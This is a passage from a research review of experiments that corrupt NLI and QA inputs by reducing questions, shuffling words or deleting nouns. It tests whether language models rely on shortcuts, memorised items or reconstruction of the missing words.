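In one passage from the reading-comprehension dataset SQuAD, John Jacob Astor gives Nikola Tesla $100,000 to develop a lighting system, and Tesla spends it on his Colorado Springs experiments. Input reduction cut the question "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" to "did". The model still gave the right answer, and its confidence rose from 0.78 to 0.91. On average, input reduction left 2.3 words of a SQuAD question and 1.5 words of an SNLI hypothesis.

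To check whether the fragments still meant anything, Feng and colleagues gave crowd workers either the intact or the reduced versions of items that the model had got right. The workers' score on SQuAD fell from 80.6 to 31.7. On SNLI, their accuracy fell from 76.4% to 27.7% for entailed pairs and from 76.2% to 60.6% for contradictions, but hardly changed for neutral pairs (55.4% to 52.7%). If the three labels count equally, accuracy fell from 69% to 47%, so people kept about 38% of their above-chance accuracy. Evidently a word or two can still be real evidence, as when the premise describes people dancing and "sleeping" alone suggests a contradiction.

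The model's accuracy on these items is 100% before and after reduction, because the procedure stops before the answer changes. The experiment shows that such fragments exist, but it doesn't measure how well a model handles an ordinary deletion. Feng and colleagues blame overconfidence, since normal training doesn't teach a model to be unsure about nonsense. When they trained the SQuAD model to be uncertain about reduced questions, the average reduced question grew to 5.0 words and ordinary accuracy did not fall. They used one older network for each task, so their results don't show whether model size matters.

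### Word salad

Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021), in *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, compared models of different sizes. They devised nine ways of making a text meaningless, such as putting its words in alphabetical order, shuffling them or deleting the less important half. For each method, crowd workers judged at least 80% of the results incomprehensible. In NLI, the researchers altered only one of the two sentences. They measured agreement, the share of a model's predictions that stay the same after the alteration. Random answers would give about 33% agreement.

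When the words in each hypothesis were sorted alphabetically, RoBERTa-base kept 79% of its MultiNLI predictions, with an average confidence of about 95%. Across all the alterations, BERT-base kept 67.1% of its predictions, BERT-large 69.0%, RoBERTa-base 71.7% and RoBERTa-large 73.5%. The larger model in each pair was slightly more likely to give the same answer to nonsense, by less than 2 points. Size clearly isn't the main influence, since ESIM, an older network without large-scale pre-training, also kept 73.5%.

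Agreement also covers different kinds of behaviour. For two of the nine alterations, which copy words from the premise into the hypothesis, Gupta and colleagues counted "entailment" as agreement regardless of the model's original answer. RoBERTa-base answered "entailment" 90.5% of the time when the hypothesis was the premise's words in alphabetical order. This is the same word-overlap shortcut, whereas a model that keeps its answer after a shuffle could be relying on any word in the text.

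In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled the words in both sentences of each pair in 100 different ways. They report that RoBERTa-large gave the right label to at least one shuffled version of 98.7% of MultiNLI items. A model guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once in 100 tries, so a better measure is how often a model labelled the shuffled versions correctly when it had labelled the original correctly. RoBERTa-large did so for 70.7% of shuffled versions, and DistilBERT, a much smaller compressed model, for 77.5%. By this measure the larger model was more sensitive to the loss of word order, though the two also differ in pre-training.

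### Deleting every noun

Shuffling leaves every word in the text, including cues such as "never". In *NLI Data Sanity Check*, Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues (2021) instead deleted whole classes of words. Without nouns, one MultiNLI premise became "The had been found in a in the", and its hypothesis became "The that was in the was powdered". BERT-base correctly called this pair neutral, and its overall accuracy fell only from 83.7% to 69.8%. RoBERTa-large's accuracy fell further, from 73.8% to 43.7%, on the first of the three rounds of Adversarial NLI (ANLI).

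Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026), in *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, repeated the test on eight large language models and several fine-tuned ones, using 19 corruptions. Some corruptions delete one class of words or keep only certain classes, while others shuffle single words or short runs of words, swap the two sentences, or remove the premise.

Corrupted text pushes many models towards one answer. Without nouns, Muse Glimmer 30B gave the same answer to 96% of MultiNLI items. To correct for this, the researchers took each answer's average score over all items and subtracted it from that answer's score on each item. A model that favours "neutral" everywhere is then counted as answering "neutral" only where its score for that answer is unusually high. The correction raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's retained share on MultiNLI from 22% to 49%.

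The ANLI figures in the table are averages over the three rounds.

| Retained share (%) | MultiNLI, no nouns | ANLI, no nouns | MultiNLI, no verbs | ANLI, no verbs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 72 | 24 | 81 | 66 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 68 | 14 | 76 | 50 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 70 | 19 | 79 | 49 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 63 | 29 | 74 | 60 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 47 | 25 | 66 | 56 |
| GPT-4o | 56 | 26 | 71 | 64 |
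| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 | 25 | 64 | 58 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 36 | 23 | 50 | 47 |
| Grok 4.7 (reasoning) | 43 | 38 | 60 | 68 |

Every system that answers directly kept 36% to 72% on MultiNLI without nouns, but only 14% to 29% on ANLI. Mistral Large 3's 36% is probably too low, because the researchers had no answer scores from it and couldn't correct for its bias.

The two OLMo models provide the best evidence on size because they trained on the same data. Without nouns, the shares they kept differ by 2 points on MultiNLI and 5 on ANLI, and with shuffled words both kept 52% on MultiNLI. With only the hypothesis, the larger model kept 39% on MultiNLI against 32% for the smaller one, and 30% against 24% on ANLI, so it may make somewhat more use of cues in the hypotheses. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis conclude that size makes no substantial difference, which is fair for most of the corruptions.

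Grok 4.7, the only model that reasoned before answering, kept nearly as large a share on ANLI as on MultiNLI. The researchers urge caution because they tested it on only 400 items per task and did not apply the correction. With so few items, chance alone could shift its MultiNLI share by more than ten points.

In the six models whose scores the researchers could correct, none of these deletions raised accuracy noticeably above its original level on either benchmark.

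### Memorised items or shortcuts?

MultiNLI has been public for years, so a language model might recognise a test item even without its nouns. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis looked for cases in which memorisation and shortcuts predict different results:

| Comparison | If models memorised the items | If models follow cues | Retained share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premise found in training text or not | Familiar items lose less | No difference | No consistent difference |
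| New items in MultiNLI's style, no nouns | Little accuracy survives | About as much survives as on MultiNLI | 50–75% |
| New items without the known cues, no nouns | No less survives than on the other new items | Less survives | 37–57% |
| New items, only nouns and verbs kept | No difference between the two styles | Items in MultiNLI's style lose more | 42–59% against 62–74% |

For the first row, they searched the public training text of OLMo 2, the predecessor of OLMo 3, for runs of 13 words from the test items. They found matches for 21% of MultiNLI's premises and over 70% of those in the first two ANLI rounds, so the benchmark with more matches was the less robust one. They then compared items with and without a match across four models, four test sets and five corruptions. Of the 80 differences, 7 were statistically significant, some in each direction, and about 4 would be expected by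 chance.

They also hid a word in each item and asked Qwen to restore it. At first Qwen succeeded up to 70% of the time, but mostly by copying the word from the other sentence. When the word occurred nowhere else in the item, Qwen restored it 29% of the time for MultiNLI and 27% to 34% of the time for ANLI. These similar rates give no sign that Qwen had memorized one benchmark more than the other.

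These checks are weak evidence against memorisation. Most ANLI premises come from Wikipedia, so a model can know the premise without having seen the hypothesis or the label. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) tested memorisation more directly by giving models multiple-choice questions with four identical or empty options, so that only remembering the correct letter could help. Memorisation didn't explain how those models could answer from the options alone.

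The new items are more convincing, because no tested model can have seen them. The premises come from Wikipedia text written after 1 September 2026. Two other language models wrote the hypotheses, either by following MultiNLI's instructions and examples or under rules that excluded the best-known cues, such as negation in contradictions. Volunteers labelled the pairs, and the researchers kept only those for which every label matched the intended one. This left 168 pairs in MultiNLI's style and 148 without those cues. A simple classifier given only the hypotheses scored 65.5% on the first set and 41.9% on the second.

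All eight models kept more accuracy without nouns on the MultiNLI-style pairs. When only nouns and verbs remained, the order reversed in all seven models that took this test. That corruption deletes "not", "no" and "never", so we would expect the reversal if those words had been helping. The difference for any single model is uncertain because each set has fewer than 170 pairs. The agreement between models is reassuring, although they all answered the same pairs.

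The evidence that models use shortcuts is less consistent on MultiNLI. The researchers used a hypothesis-only classifier to split its items into easy and hard ones. When nouns were removed, accuracy fell 7.5 points less on easy items than on hard ones for OLMo 32B, 4.0 points less for OLMo 7B and 2.0 points less for Qwen. For GPT-4o, it fell 9.2 points more on easy items, and most of the other models showed no reliable difference. On the new MultiNLI-style pairs, the smaller OLMo model had the larger gap, at 17.8 points compared with 10.9. The split therefore doesn't show that either size depends more on these cues.

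The known cues also don't seem to explain the whole contrast between MultiNLI and ANLI. Without nouns, the seven models that answer directly kept on average 33 points more on MultiNLI than on ANLI, but only 14 points more on the new pairs with cues than on those without. The amount of text deleted may explain part of the rest. Nouns make up 33% of MultiNLI's words but 41% to 52% of ANLI's, according to Talman and colleagues' 2021 counts, which cover eight classes of words. Verbs are more common in MultiNLI (23% against 14% to 21%), and deleting them instead of nouns reduced the average gap between the benchmarks from 33 points to 14. The models still lost more on ANLI, even though a smaller share of its words was deleted, so the amount of deleted text isn't the whole explanation either.

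### Could a model fill in the gaps?

If a model stays accurate after nouns are removed because it infers them from context, as a good reader would, that accuracy isn't a fault. Talman, Apidianaki and colleagues tested this ability in RoBERTa-base, using a paraphrase dataset, in *How Does Data Corruption Affect Natural Language Understanding Models?* (2022). They hid the first noun of each sentence and asked the model to restore it. It succeeded 34.1% of the time when the rest of the sentence was intact and 14.7% when the other nouns were also missing. For verbs, the figures were 66.4% and 31.1%.

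So the model can fill some gaps, though it rarely recovers a noun. The test may overstate this ability because a marker showed where the missing word had been, and a corrupted test item has no such marker. The test may also understate the ability because it accepted only the exact word, when a near-synonym would often be good enough for judging a paraphrase.

Newer models can probably reconstruct more. *Language Re-generation* (2026) reports that language models can restore scrambled sentences to a considerable extent, although they fail on long sentences that are fully shuffled. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) gave 12 models only the answer options from multiple-choice questions. The models often tried to guess the missing question in their written reasoning. On a school science test, those guesses matched the real question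 in 83% of the cases where the model then answered correctly, but in only 9% where it answered wrongly. Such reconstruction might explain why Grok kept so much of its performance on ANLI, but nobody has checked its reasoning for it.

Some corrupted items can be labelled correctly without reconstructing the missing words. BERT labelled the premise "To be sure, not all are" and the hypothesis "Every single is a" as a contradiction. A person could do the same without knowing what the sentences were about, because "not all" conflicts with "every single".

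Human accuracy on the same corrupted items would show how much meaning the deletions remove. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' volunteers labelled only intact pairs, and the 2021 study describes its noun-free sentences as almost unintelligible without testing this on people. People have been tested on other alterations, with varying results. Gupta's crowd workers, told to reconstruct the text as well as they could, labelled 35% of the altered NLI pairs correctly, compared with 77% of the originals. Sinha and colleagues gave shuffled pairs to two experts, who scored 58.1% and 37.8%. People normally score about 92% on MultiNLI, so the first expert kept roughly 42% of the usual above-chance accuracy and the second 8%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis' models kept between 32% and 52% of theirs on shuffled MultiNLI, a range that includes the better expert's 42%. The comparison is rough, because Sinha and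 colleagues chose only shuffled pairs that RoBERTa-large had labelled correctly, and half of these came from originals that it had got wrong.

Suppose people kept 60% of their above-chance accuracy on MultiNLI without nouns, about as much as the models do. The remaining words would then carry enough information to answer without a shortcut, so the models' success would not be evidence that they use one. If people kept only 10%, the models would have to be using something people don't, either cues or a better ability to guess missing words. To find out which, researchers could first let people study a few hundred labelled MultiNLI pairs, from which they could learn that "never" goes with contradiction. If their accuracy on noun-free pairs then rose to the models' level, the cues would be enough to explain the models' accuracy. Researchers could also have people label noun-free ANLI items.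 If people, like the models, lost far more accuracy there than on MultiNLI, much of the difference between the benchmarks would come from how much information the deletion removes.

### The benchmark and the model

OLMo 3 32B still scored about 73% on MultiNLI with the nouns removed, so a score of 73% on that benchmark is no evidence that a system uses the nouns. On the first round of ANLI, the same model scored about 43% without nouns, not far above chance, so a high score there is much better evidence that a system uses them. This holds whether the accuracy that remains without nouns comes from cues, guesswork or memory.

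As with partial-input baselines, though, knowledge of the world can keep accuracy high without any cues. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis also tested BioASQ, a set of biomedical yes/no questions with passages of evidence. When they removed the passages completely, five models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance. A classifier trained on the questions' wording did no better than always giving the most common answer, so the models probably answered from their knowledge of biology.

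A model that stays accurate when part of the input is removed may still use that part when it is present. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, selected items that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had labelled correctly, then rewrote the premise so that a different label became right. For the hypothesis "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert", they moved the girl from a green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment. RoBERTa-base, trained on ordinary SNLI, labelled about 73% of the rewritten SNLI pairs correctly, compared with 16% for the word-counting model. RoBERTa did much worse when a neutral pair became an entailment (42%), so it didn't always give the premise enough weight. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*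 (2023) covers more tasks and finds that models given the full input may still rely on cues from only part of it, depending on the task and the data.

The large language models scored 93% to 98% on the intact new pairs without the known cues, so they don't need those cues to do the task. But the nearly equal retained shares of the two OLMo models don't show whether either model would follow such a cue when the rest of the text contradicts it. Testing that requires an anti-shortcut test set or mirrored items like those Niven and Kao used.
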